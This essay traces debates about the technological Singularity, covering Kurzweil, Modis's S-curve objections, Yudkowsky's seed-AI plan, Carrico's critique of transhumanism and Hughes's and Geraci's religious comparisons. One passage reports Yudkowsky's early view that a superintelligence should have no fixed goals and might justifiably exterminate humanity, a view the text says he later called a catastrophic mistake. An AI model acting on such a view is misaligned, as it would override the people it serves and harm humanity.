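The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil that his equations were too cautious, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If one invention halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the speed of the chip, the task runs four times as fast. If this makes computing power rise exponentially with knowledge, both become infinite at a finite date. They agreed that this was too optimistic, because new ideas often replace old ones instead of adding to them. But Moravec found that much weaker assumptions still led to infinity,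 including computing power that rises only with the square of knowledge. In the growth equation Ord uses, Kurzweil's original assumption corresponds to r = 1 and the square to r = 2.

Kurzweil then noticed that he could derive the square himself by assuming that spending on computers also rises in proportion to knowledge. He did not accept the infinite result, which was "difficult for me to imagine", and assumed that the formulas stop just short of it. He may well be right that nothing becomes infinite, but he had no measurement of where the real exponent lay between 1 and 2. Whether growth was explosive or merely exponential depended on what he called "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

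### Modis and the ceiling

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) opens with graphs of milestones in cosmic and human history, from the Big Bang to the Internet, that arrive faster and faster. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, objected that all the data for these graphs came from two of his own articles and were weak. Of his fourteen lists of milestones, one had arrived without dates, which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a homework assignment that a biology professor had put online. According to Modis, Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

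This seriously weakens the graph. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will look crowded towards the end, and combining fifteen lists that draw on each other can't correct for that. The problem is less serious for Kurzweil's data on computing, which other people could check.

Modis's more general objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Natural growth follows the logistic or S-curve, in which the speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much is left before a ceiling:

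$X(t) = \dfrac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. At first, the curve looks almost the same as an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that the exponential is 15 percent too high by the time growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. A forecaster who can see the two curves diverging should therefore expect only about another sevenfold increase.

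He used this to argue against Kurzweil's "knee", the point at which an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards. An exponential has no such point, since it always grows by the same percentage, and the apparent knee moves when you change the scale of the graph. Modis suggested that what people call the knee is the moment when growth begins to have a serious effect on society. In his 2006 review, he found that this moment came at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling for world population, American oil production and Moore's Law. He concluded that if 2045 is the knee for computing, computers can become at most a hundred times more powerful after that. Kurzweil expected them to improve by a factor of more than 10²⁶.

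If the knee depends on the observer's judgement, as Modis said, then so does the ceiling he derived from it. He also chose his examples from cases in which growth had already slowed or was about to. An S-curve looks like an exponential early on, so early data contain almost no information about how high the ceiling is. His own forecasts had this problem. In 2012, when Intel's largest chip had about three billion transistors, he expected the number on a chip to grow at most eightfold, but chips with more than 90 billion were on sale by 2023. He thought that Internet use outside the United States and Europe would level off at a third of the population within ten years, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world was online.

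Kurzweil generally answered the S-curve objection by arguing that growth has ceilings but will not reach them until after the Singularity, and that new S-curves take over from old ones in the meantime. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, replied that growth slows between one curve and the next. He later added that the whole series sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Neither man could show from the data where that larger curve would bend.

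Kurzweil gave a better reply about the knee to another critic, the writer Kevin Kelly. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* compared two periods of the Internet's growth. When the Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the world changed. On this account, the knee reflects the growth's effect on society rather than the shape of the curve, which is close to what Modis had suggested.

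One of Modis's points has held up well. He calculated in 2012 that if milestones were arriving exponentially faster, 2025 alone would contain more of them than the whole twentieth century. A great deal happened in AI in 2025, but it would be hard to argue that the year produced more milestones than a century that included antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the Moon landings and the computer.

### Wall or surge

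When More and Kurzweil debated in February 2002, More began by distinguishing three meanings of the Singularity. The first, the wall, was Vinge's horizon. The second, which he associated with Moravec, was an intelligence explosion that leaves humans behind. The third, More's own, was the surge, a historically rapid passage from human to posthuman life. In a surge, people might change in stages and at different times, with no moment at which everything becomes infinite.

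Kurzweil said his equations supported the surge. He took the wall to require infinite change, which is not quite what More meant, since finite change can also outpace people's ability to follow it. Kurzweil also answered this version of the wall, arguing that people would enhance their own minds as change proceeded, so someone, even if only a superintelligence, would understand what was happening at every point.

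Kurzweil and Max More had a larger disagreement about what could slow progress. More had watched companies buy excellent software and fail to benefit because nobody reorganised the work around it. He expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that some farmers still plough with oxen, and this has not delayed Intel. The example misses the point because Intel does not depend on those farmers. Hanson's bottlenecks are things that the fast-moving industry itself depends on, such as trained staff, factories and regulatory approval. Kurzweil's other evidence was better. The time between the invention of a technology and its wide adoption had been getting shorter, and he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, though by his own figures that was a sixth of the pace of hardware.

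Despite these disagreements, Kurzweil's and More's dates differed surprisingly little. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, within a range from 2020 to 2100, and Kurzweil calculated that their estimates were perhaps five years apart. More had pointed out that differences between such estimates can change which plans make sense. Someone who expects a transformation in 25 years might reasonably spend nearly everything now, whereas someone who expects it in 50 or more should save and let the returns build up.

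More also worried about how the idea affected people who believed it. Millions of Christians expect a rapture, in which God carries the saved away to a better place, and he feared that the Singularity would appeal to the same wish. He called those who simply waited for the Singularity "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of a "distressing number" of life-extension enthusiasts who apparently did not exercise or eat well because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time. The danger was greatest, he thought, when people gave the Singularity a fixed date and treated it as the inevitable result of other people's work.

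Kurzweil said he disliked passivity too, but he suggested that people might have an inborn longing for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". More asked who could have given people this longing if nobody designed them. Kurzweil then made the milder claim that the longing is useful to a species that can extend its own abilities. Neither claim is evidence that a Singularity will happen, since people could long for salvation for many other reasons. Kurzweil also insisted that stopping technology was essentially impossible, and that it would flow around obstacles like a river around stones. Anyone who accepted this view would have little reason to do anything except wait. More objected that progress was very likely but not inevitable, and that a local delay could kill people, such as patients waiting for stem cell treatments.

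### A plan to cause it

Yudkowsky had the same complaint about Kurzweil. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting the Singularity, and that the idea of influencing it met with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky's own approach was more radical, as he had been trying to bring the Singularity about for several years. In the 1998 discussion, when he was 18 or 19, he explained that the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts was a target, not a prediction.

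He explained in that discussion that he believed intelligence was mainly a matter of writing the right program. He thought that with hardware as powerful as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He also thought that developing AI quickly was safer, because it had to arrive before weapons based on nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom). And he assumed that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence would find them and act on them. On that assumption, nobody should give an AI fixed goals, and an AI that exterminated humanity would have a compelling reason.

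Vinge found Yudkowsky's argument eloquent but was wary of it. Yudkowsky had claimed that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable, and Vinge pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true.

*The Singularitarian Principles* turned the outlook into a creed for activists. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed writing a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code until it could decide for itself what to do next. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target and said 2005 would be better. In 2000, he and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build the program. The sociologist James Hughes later described the Institute's outlook as messianic.

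Both dates passed without a seed AI, and Flare, a new programming language intended for the project, was never finished. The large jumps in AI came instead from companies with enormous computing budgets. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky abandoned the plan's most important assumption, that a very intelligent machine would become good by itself. If the plan had worked on schedule, it would have produced a superintelligence designed around a theory of morality that he soon came to consider a catastrophic mistake. The Institute turned from building AI quickly to working out how anyone could build it safely. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and by 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI.

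## 2004 to 2013: the charge that technology is being made transcendent

Max More worried that the Singularity would attract people who longed for a rapture, but he remained a transhumanist. Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, came to believe that transhumanists had little to offer except that longing. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a technoprogressive think tank that Nick Bostrom co-founded. Carrico kept his technoprogressive politics after he began calling other members of the movement "Robot Cultists".

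He criticized what he called superlative futurology, meaning talk of technology bringing superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. His argument mixes conceptual and factual claims, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

### Three promises and three attributes of God

In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched each promise with a traditional attribute of God and an ordinary activity he thought the promise displaced.

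| Attribute of God | Promise | What the promise displaces |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth |

Warranted knowledge is what people establish by testing claims and defending them to one another. A machine that always had the right answer, like an all-knowing God, would seem to make this work unnecessary. Consensual healthcare is treatment that informed people freely choose, with its risks and compromises. Superlongevity means having a body that no longer fails, which Carrico connects with the power of a God whom nothing can harm. Commonwealth means the resources and institutions that people share and have to argue about. If machines could make anything for almost nothing, everybody would receive what they wanted, as if from a perfectly good God,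 and could stop arguing.

He thought each promise took its emotional appeal from the first column and its meaning from the third. For example, the hope that medicine will let people live for a thousand years makes sense to listeners because they know about vaccines, transplants and clinical trials. It excites them because they would no longer have to fear death, which none of these offers. Without the medicine, nothing would explain how anyone could live so long. The hope would be ordinary support for better healthcare if it didn't also promise an escape from death.

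Carrico's scheme is an illuminating way to read transhumanist writing, but the pairings are loose. Immortality is usually a separate attribute of God, and unlimited goods suit omnipotence at least as well as benevolence. By 2013 Carrico himself had replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", which also covers enhanced abilities and the transfer of minds into computers. He relied on his reading of transhumanist texts, so if the scheme is meant to describe people's motives, somebody would still have to find out whether those who expect superintelligence want from it what believers want from God.

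### The charge of incoherence

Carrico argued that people who want technology to make them godlike inherit the contradictions between God's attributes that theologians have long struggled to resolve. A God who knows everything in advance seems unable to change his mind, and so is not all-powerful. He also doesn't seem perfectly good if he allows evils he knows about and could prevent.

This is a conceptual claim, so no experiment could settle it, and it is a weaker objection than he suggests. He granted that no technology could deliver literal omniscience or omnipotence, and most Singularitarians would agree. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to be far better than any human at every intellectual activity. A machine could meet that standard and still be ignorant of many things, so the theological contradiction doesn't apply.

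Carrico was more persuasive about abundance. In his 2009 reply to the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov, he described a finite world full of "infinite and incompatible aspirations". In such a world, a society could be very rich and still need politics just as much. If one group wants to flood a valley for a reservoir and another wants to keep living there, cheap manufactured goods may make it easier to compensate the losers, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the valley.

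Carrico also found a gap in an argument by Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who hoped people would one day upload their minds to computers. Prisco reasoned that nothing is supernatural, so bodies and minds are machines, which engineers can in principle copy and improve. On the IEET website, Carrico replied that a machine is something somebody devised. Scientists can study organisms and other complex systems that nobody devised, so people need not be machines even if nothing is supernatural. He added that information always needs a physical carrier, so it is unclear what it would mean for a self to "migrate" out of a body.

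The reply shows that Prisco's inference is invalid, but not that his conclusion is false. Nobody designed the valves of the human heart, yet surgeons can replace them with artificial ones. Neither man knew enough about brains to say whether the same could be done for a mind.

Anissimov had openly embraced all three promises as goals. Carrico (2009) replied in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* that if Anissimov meant only that better medicine, software and manufacturing would be good, nearly everyone already agreed, and nobody needed a movement to say it. If he meant something more, he was commandeering this work for a project at odds with what doctors, programmers and engineers were doing. But a goal can be controversial and still fit with ordinary scientific work. A biologist who wants to slow ageing itself, instead of treating cancer and heart disease separately, is proposing something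 many people would dispute, but would still work with the same cells, animals and trials as other researchers.

### No technology in general

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns treats technology as one thing that moves at one speed. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) argued that there are only particular tools and techniques, which people fund, test, sell, misuse, repair and throw away. He cited a joke by the futurist Jamais Cascio that technology is anything invented since you turned 13, and noted that people rarely use the word for clothes, farmland and languages, though these are artificial too.

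Carrico argued that if technology in general does not exist, it can't accelerate. He had put the point more factually in 2007 in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, replying to a blogger called Roko (the reply appears in the same archive as Carrico, 2007). He wrote that some lines of research were speeding up for the time being, others were stalling or failing, and others were combining in unexpected ways.

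The conceptual version of the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out measuring inflation. There is no price in general, only the prices of bread, rent, haircuts and other things, but statisticians can still calculate a rate of inflation once they specify which goods they are counting and how much weight each one gets. A different basket gives a different rate. Anyone who says that technology is accelerating also needs to specify what they are counting and how they weight it. Kurzweil's lists of milestones were a poor basket, for the reasons Modis gave.

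A forecaster could, at least in principle, test the factual version by choosing a set of technologies and measures in advance, then checking after ten years whether most of them had sped up. Choosing them afterwards would be much less convincing, because some technologies will always have done well recently.

None of this does much to weaken the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's argument concerns only the design of intelligent machines, and Carrico accepted that single lines of technology can accelerate. But Singularitarians often also infer that faster progress in AI will bring faster progress in medicine, energy and everything else, and his objection does apply to that inference. Each of those fields has its own bottlenecks, so each needs a separate argument that its progress will speed up.

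Carrico also drew the political conclusion that if there is no technology in general, it makes no sense to be for or against it. In an essay reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he said that people should support or oppose particular developments according to their likely effects on those who have to live with them. This seems right, whether or not a statistician could construct an index of progress.

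### What "inevitable" leaves out

Anissimov had told Carrico that the question with intelligence-enhancing technologies was not "if" but "when". Carrico thought this phrasing made political decisions look like facts of nature. He borrowed the idea of myth from the French critic Roland Barthes, who thought a myth presents something people made, and could have made differently, as inevitable. He also took from C. S. Lewis the observation that humanity's so-called power over nature is a power that some people have and may or may not let others benefit from.

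Several of his examples are promises that did not come true, such as that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter and that computers would produce the paperless office. Automation did raise productivity, but in his account most of the gains went to the rich, because unions were weak and taxes were not progressive enough. In his most telling example, American senators cited rising life expectancy as a reason to raise the retirement age, which would take money from people who worked for a living, even though their life expectancy had risen much less than the senators assumed.

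Even if a technology is certain to arrive, that does not determine who will own it, who can use it or who will pay for the damage. "It's coming anyway" is therefore never a complete argument for a policy. Carrico gave examples of claims that a technology is inevitable, but no evidence about whether people who hear them stop arguing about these choices.

Carrico was also not always fair to the people he quoted. In 2009 Anissimov called the three promises "seemingly inevitable", but only if civilisation kept progressing and did not blow itself up. He also said there was no guarantee that anyone now living would see them fulfilled. Carrico focused on the word "inevitable" and compared it to the certainty of fundamentalists.

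### Whether believers form a sect

Carrico (2008) thought that belief in an idealised future tends to produce a closed group, because believers can't inspect the future and so make it feel real by professing it to one another. Carrico (2007) had argued in *Superlative Church* that such a group has a reason to resist new ideas, since shared enthusiasm for certain outcomes holds it together and anyone who doubts those outcomes threatens it.

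As evidence, Carrico pointed out that a 1990 book by Ed Regis and works published more than a decade later featured the same technologies, heroes and promises, although they all predicted unimaginable change. His exchanges with Prisco supplied more evidence. Prisco compared Carrico's attitude towards transhumanists with homophobia, arguing that in both cases people faced exclusion from politics over something irrelevant to it. He conceded that the suffering involved was not remotely comparable. But being gay, unlike transhumanism, involves no predictions about technology, and a group that treats criticism of its forecasts as an attack on its identity will find those forecasts hard to correct.

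This claim is testable, and the evidence is mixed. By the time Carrico was writing, Yudkowsky had publicly abandoned the central assumption of his own plan, which members of a closed sect seldom do. The New Atlantis, a journal whose writers were also critical of transhumanism, called one of Carrico's attacks "pretty much spot-on" but judged the comparison with a cult mostly wrong. It warned that repeating "Robot Cultists" made him sound as insular as the people he was attacking. The IEET's *Transhumanism's Dark Side* was more sympathetic in 2012, and said the term was beginning to suit those who had explicitly adopted a form of transhumanism as a religion. Hughes has traced how such groups developed within the movement.

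Eric Yu, one of Carrico's readers, asked why being like a cult would be bad in itself, since what matters is what a group does. The question matters for forecasting because, if members suffer socially for changing their minds, their agreement is weaker evidence to an outsider, though their arguments may still be good.

### Whether the talk distorts decisions

Carrico paid attention to transhumanism, a small movement, partly because he thought it did disproportionate harm. In the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he argued that its simple, dramatic stories appealed to the media and to people already frightened by rapid change. The stories also helped powerful institutions, which could claim special knowledge of where technology was going and use that claim to bypass public debate. He also thought the movement expressed in an extreme form what business leaders and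 development agencies said more politely, so studying it helped him understand them.

Prisco denied that his beliefs had any such effect. A superintelligence was so far off, he said, that it had no bearing on what he thought about healthcare or network security. Carrico answered with three cases:

- Programmers who look forward to machines with real judgement write software that "corrects" what authors meant to say. He took this example from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.
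- Hopes and fears about immortality distort discussions of new medical treatments, including among conservatives who accuse researchers of playing God.
- Officials and scientists argue over whether "nanotechnology" means existing work on very small structures or imaginary machines that build anything, and the answer affects where public money goes.

Carrico's cases are plausible, but they don't show enough to support his argument. Prisco replied that he hated automatic correction and always switched it off, despite expecting real AI fairly soon. One user doesn't refute a claim about programmers, but Carrico had not shown that the programmers who built the feature held the beliefs he attributed to them. A simpler explanation for the feature is that many customers make typing errors. The nanotechnology case is better because researchers could check it against budgets and grant decisions. People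 still dispute whether talk of the Singularity diverts attention, and much better evidence is now available.

Roko compared transhumanists to a ship's lookout and argued that, although they might be wrong about what they saw on the horizon, others should at least make contingency plans. Carrico responded with a parody in which Professor Zed, in a jungle laboratory, is about to release "goofog" and kill every mammal and mollusc on Earth. Carrico put the chance at only 5 percent and mockingly concluded that this justified giving a billion dollars to the institute that fights goofog. He added that the institute could raise the predicted number of deaths if a billion dollars seemed like a lot.

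The parody works against anyone who relies only on the size of the disaster, since people can invent disasters of any size. But nobody has any reason to think that goofog exists. To apply the parody to AI, Carrico needed to show that the reasons for expecting dangerous AI were no better. He didn't, and instead recommended ending secret military budgets, agreeing on international rules for automated weapons and policing malicious software. These measures would be sensible whether or not a superintelligence is possible, which makes them attractive to a planner who isn't sure.

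### Ten points from "Utilitarian"

The most careful reply came from a commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" and answered the critique in ten numbered points under the "Superlative Summary" on Carrico's blog. The commenter agreed with much of the critique. They accepted that literal immortality and a world without scarcity were almost certainly impossible, that enthusiasts for nanotechnology paid too little attention to politics, and that dogmatic libertarians were too common among transhumanists. They also agreed that some AI researchers in the movement had for years made extreme claims about how soon they would succeed, and that transhumanists gave too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists.

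On religion, "Utilitarian" granted that Singularitarians and believers may have similar motives, but pointed out that people also have similar motives for taking homeopathic remedies and antibiotics. Only the antibiotics cure infections, and you can't learn that by studying the patients' motives. The commenter also saw nothing transcendent in the idea that a self-improving AI might go through a period of rapid positive feedback. Whether that happens depends on how the process works.

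Other disagreements came from differing values or missing evidence. "Utilitarian" gave more weight than Carrico to future generations, and so to preventing human extinction. Carrico said he had no objection to discussing such risks democratically, but he thought the discussion had come to resemble the rhetoric of the war on terror and encouraged governments to give more power to the police and more money to the military. They also disagreed about whether bold talk of longer lives helps or hurts medical research. Carrico believed it attracted quacks and provoked opposition. "Utilitarian" noted that activists had changed research priorities for cancer and HIV, and considered the question empirical.

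"Utilitarian" also suspected that Carrico considered superintelligent AI less likely than the commenter did, whether within 25, 50 or 1,000 years. Carrico refused to discuss feasibility until its advocates could show that they knew what "intelligent" meant. A few paragraphs later, he put the chances of two routes to advanced AI, evolution from computer viruses and deliberate construction, "sufficiently close to zero" that comparing them was a waste of time. This is inconsistent, because if the word is too vague for anyone to estimate a probability, it is also too vague for him to say that the probability is nearly zero. "Utilitarian" suggested systematically surveying AI researchers, as climate scientists had done, which would at least have given the two of them some estimates to discuss.

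### Transhumanism without superlatives

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, accepted the critique of superlatives but denied that it applied to him. Cannon (2008), in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, agreed with Carrico that nobody encounters anything absolute, but argued that this rules out encountering the absolutely finite as well as the absolutely infinite. He therefore saw no reason to share Carrico's "faith in human finitude". The God he believes in keeps gaining knowledge and power without reaching a final state.

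By the next year, Carrico was suggesting that a transhumanist who gave up the superlatives would be left with only technoprogressive politics. Cannon (2009) disagreed in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, arguing that a person can want to extend human powers step by step, without aiming for a final perfection, and still want more than universal healthcare and reproductive choice. This position avoids both the charge of incoherence and the dilemma that Carrico put to Anissimov later in 2009.

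But Cannon partly conceded the point about sects. He thought ideologies draw some of their strength from the features Carrico called cult-like, because myth and beauty move people whom moderate arguments do not. He expected something like transhumanism or Mormonism to outlast any creed of "eloquent moderation".

Other transhumanists gave similar answers to other critics. Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism* replied to the philosopher Don Ihde that almost no one fit his charges of seeking paradise and claiming to predict the future. Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology* made a related point about the theologian Ted Peters, arguing that most transhumanists had already absorbed his warnings. The prophets of the time, who gave dates and promised eternal life, show that Ihde's targets existed, though perhaps not how many transhumanists agreed with them.

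### The dismissal of AI, thirteen years on

In 2013 Carrico argued against expecting AI. He said its champions had always been wrong to say it was imminent, and their idea of intelligence left out its intuitive, social and bodily sides. He also said the brain is more like a gland than a computer. In his view, futurists ignored all this because they trusted Moore's Law to produce first an AI, then one equal to a human, and then a superhuman one. If their assumptions were as wrong as they looked, he argued, Moore's Law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence "any time soon" than a growing pile of sand or abacuses.

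AI systems now hold long conversations about almost any subject, write and repair software, and do original mathematics, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. No system yet surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, so his sentence about superintelligence might still be literally true, depending on what he meant by "soon". His reasons have held up much less well. The failures of earlier forecasters turned out to be a poor guide to the next decade. Engineers did not have to copy the brain, so it hardly mattered whether the brain resembles a gland. They also made rapid progress without agreeing on what intelligence is, which undermines his refusal to discuss feasibility before someone defined it.

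Comparing computing power to a pile of sand is partly right. Faster chips alone would not have produced these systems, because researchers also needed ways to train neural networks and huge amounts of data. But once they had those, adding computing power made the systems far more capable, whereas adding sand to a pile only makes it bigger.

Carrico's appeal to the experts is also dated. In 2009 he could say that the Singularity Institute and similar groups had no serious grant money and that no serious scientists shared their preoccupations. Now the heads of leading AI companies talk about the Singularity in public. They may be wrong, and they have products to sell, but nobody can now dismiss the idea by saying that only outsiders take it seriously. But the change supports another of his claims, that the language of a marginal movement suits powerful institutions. He had also predicted in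 2007 that only corporations and the military would have the resources to build such a machine, and companies with enormous budgets did build the leading systems.

Much of the critique does not depend on what AI can do. Progress in AI doesn't show that technology in general is accelerating, and it has not yet extended anyone's life to a thousand years or ended political conflict over resources. It also doesn't make any particular distribution of the benefits inevitable. If software can do an accountant's work, the savings might go to the accountants, their employers, their clients or the company that owns the software, and law and bargaining will strongly influence who gets them.

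Carrico was "absolutely certain" that even if he was wrong and something like superintelligence did arrive, it would emerge from a series of piecemeal struggles over practical questions, and that futurists' arguments years in advance would not clarify any of them. The first prediction fits AI fairly well so far, with separate fights over copyright, chips, jobs and the use of AI in schools. His prediction about futurists' arguments has not held up. "Utilitarian" had predicted that published research on the implications of AI could lead future corporate or military projects to take safety more seriously. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were discussing how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals its builders intend long before anyone could build one, and AI companies now employ whole teams to work on this practical problem.

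## From 2008: the comparison with apocalyptic religion

Carrico saw the religious longing in transhumanism as a reason to reject it. The sociologist James Hughes, who founded the IEET with Bostrom, remained a transhumanist but thought the longing called for caution. He believed such hopes and fears arise whenever people consider very large changes, so people should learn to recognise the mistakes that come with them.

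In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) defined millennialism to include a redeemer who casts down the evil and raises up the righteous. He found this pattern in early Christianity and Islam, and among Chinese peasants who followed men claiming to be the coming Buddha. He also found it in revolutionary socialism and fascism, whose followers appealed to science or the nation instead of prophecy.

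### Four errors of judgment

The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Hughes borrowed three types of millennialism from Christian theology, which differ over what people can do to bring the good world about:

- **Premillennialists** expect terrible times until God steps in. They are usually fatalists, who think nobody can change the date or the result. Hughes's secular example is the kind of Marxism in which capitalism destroys itself by its own workings.
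- **Amillennialists** believe the new age has already begun, in an institution such as the Church. Foreign communists who thought Stalin's Soviet Union was a paradise were a secular version.
- **Postmillennialists** think people must build the good world themselves. This belief inspired American campaigners against slavery, and Lenin's revolutionaries held something like it.

Stripe's announcement that the singularity began on January 1 has the amillennial form, though Stripe did not promise its investors the Kingdom of Heaven.

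Hughes then described four errors. Utopians are too optimistic, apocalyptic thinkers are too pessimistic, and fatalists, such as most premillennialists, believe nothing they do will matter. The messianic error is the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. He classed Kurzweil as a utopian and later said that the Singularity Institute was his example of the messianic error. He described its work as a "semi-monastic" attempt to build a literal *deus ex machina*, and called this magical thinking.

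None of these attitudes is always a mistake. Hughes pointed out that fear of the apocalypse was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that people like Gandhi or Einstein sometimes do have a unique role. So the messianic label applies to a group only if it lacks good grounds for its confidence. The Institute lacked such grounds in 2000, when it was planning to write its seed AI.

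Hughes thought people who make any of the four errors tend to neglect ordinary politics, underrate what voters, laws and public agencies can do, and divide everyone else into friends and enemies.

But Hughes did not think apocalyptic feeling always leads to bad planning. In the late 1990s, engineers realised that old software which stored years as two digits might fail on 1 January 2000. Some people bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems, and there were few serious failures. Hughes credited the repairs, and partly the anxiety that had motivated them. He may have given them too much credit, since countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. By contrast, he thought fear had inflated American spending on bioterrorism defence after 2001, at the expense of work on more likely dangers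 such as pandemic flu.

The software bug was also unusually easy to plan for because planners knew the fault, the date and the remedy, none of which they know for the Singularity.

### Three wings and a fight over the board

*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) traces the wish for longer lives and a better society from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* through religious prophecy to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a novel whose scientists work to prolong life and restore youth. The modern part of the history covers three wings of one small movement.

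The Extropians were libertarians who expected technology to make the state irrelevant. In the late 1990s, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the more academic and politically mixed World Transhumanist Association, which tried to make transhumanism respectable. Hughes thought that when the association gave up the dramatic message, it left an opening for the Singularitarians, who took up that message. The technoprogressives, Hughes's own wing, wanted public money for research, safety rules, and universal healthcare that would give everyone access to enhancement.

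He also explained why libertarians might find the Singularity appealing. If technology advances on its own, nobody needs governments to bring the Singularity about. And if governments are too slow to prevent a disaster, only small groups of programmers can affect the outcome.

Hughes surveyed the Association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Those on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, and by 2007 16 percent called themselves technoprogressive. About two-thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and 8 percent were Christian. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment instead of divine help. Most Singularitarians expected the Singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists agreed. So a critic who uses Kurzweil to represent transhumanists probably misdescribes most of them. The surveys are much less informative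 about Singularitarians, because they covered the members of an association that had deliberately played down their message.

According to Hughes, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the Association's board and pushed out the left. They installed allies including Patri Friedman, who wanted to build independent floating cities. Hughes thought money from the investor Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main backer, then helped them dominate the movement. Hughes ran the IEET and was on the losing side, so the winners would presumably describe these events differently. But if he was even roughly right, the movement's leaders changed its public message without changing most members' minds.

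### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the comparison more precise. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within this world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so they can live there. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he traced the alienation to dualism, a division of the world into two opposed parts, and added another element, a guarantee that the good part will win.

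| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body |
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| New world | God's kingdom | Cyberspace |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot or virtual bodies for copied minds |
| Guarantee | God's plan | Evolution and exponential progress |

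The parallels extend to the resurrection of the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil both suggested that future computers could simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals.

This scheme describes two authors well. AI and Faith, an organisation that interviewed Geraci, quotes him as finding "a perfect match" between how people in AI talk and Protestant visions of salvation. That overstates the similarity. Geraci himself acknowledged that the engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The scheme also doesn't fit I. J. Good's argument, in which a machine designs better machines and nobody has to leave their body. Most of the religious material in Geraci's table concerns uploading, which an intelligence explosion does not require.

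For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. He followed the ideas from popular science into online games, philosophy and government research funding. This fieldwork is good evidence that the ideas had spread, but interviews with enthusiasts can't show how many people believed them. Neither can the publicity he cited, such as a *Rolling Stone* profile of Kurzweil and a sold-out documentary about him, since people who bought tickets may only have been curious.

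Geraci also looked at Japan, where robots had a different place in religious life. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. If engineers can build advanced robots without expecting the end of the world, the expectation probably comes from Western culture, not the engineering. But Geraci compared American bestsellers with Japanese factory rituals, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of evidence he used rather than from the cultures.

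### Other ancestors

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, thought Geraci had left out race. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, 2019), he objected that Geraci, in writing of "our" religious concerns, presented a European history as everyone's. Ali pointed to the monk Joachim of Fiore, who in the twelfth century identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist. Columbus, who held some of Joachim's views, saw himself as a messianic figure who would help liberate Jerusalem. In Ali's account, Western apocalyptic thought has long relied on an enemy, often a Muslim or a colonised person.

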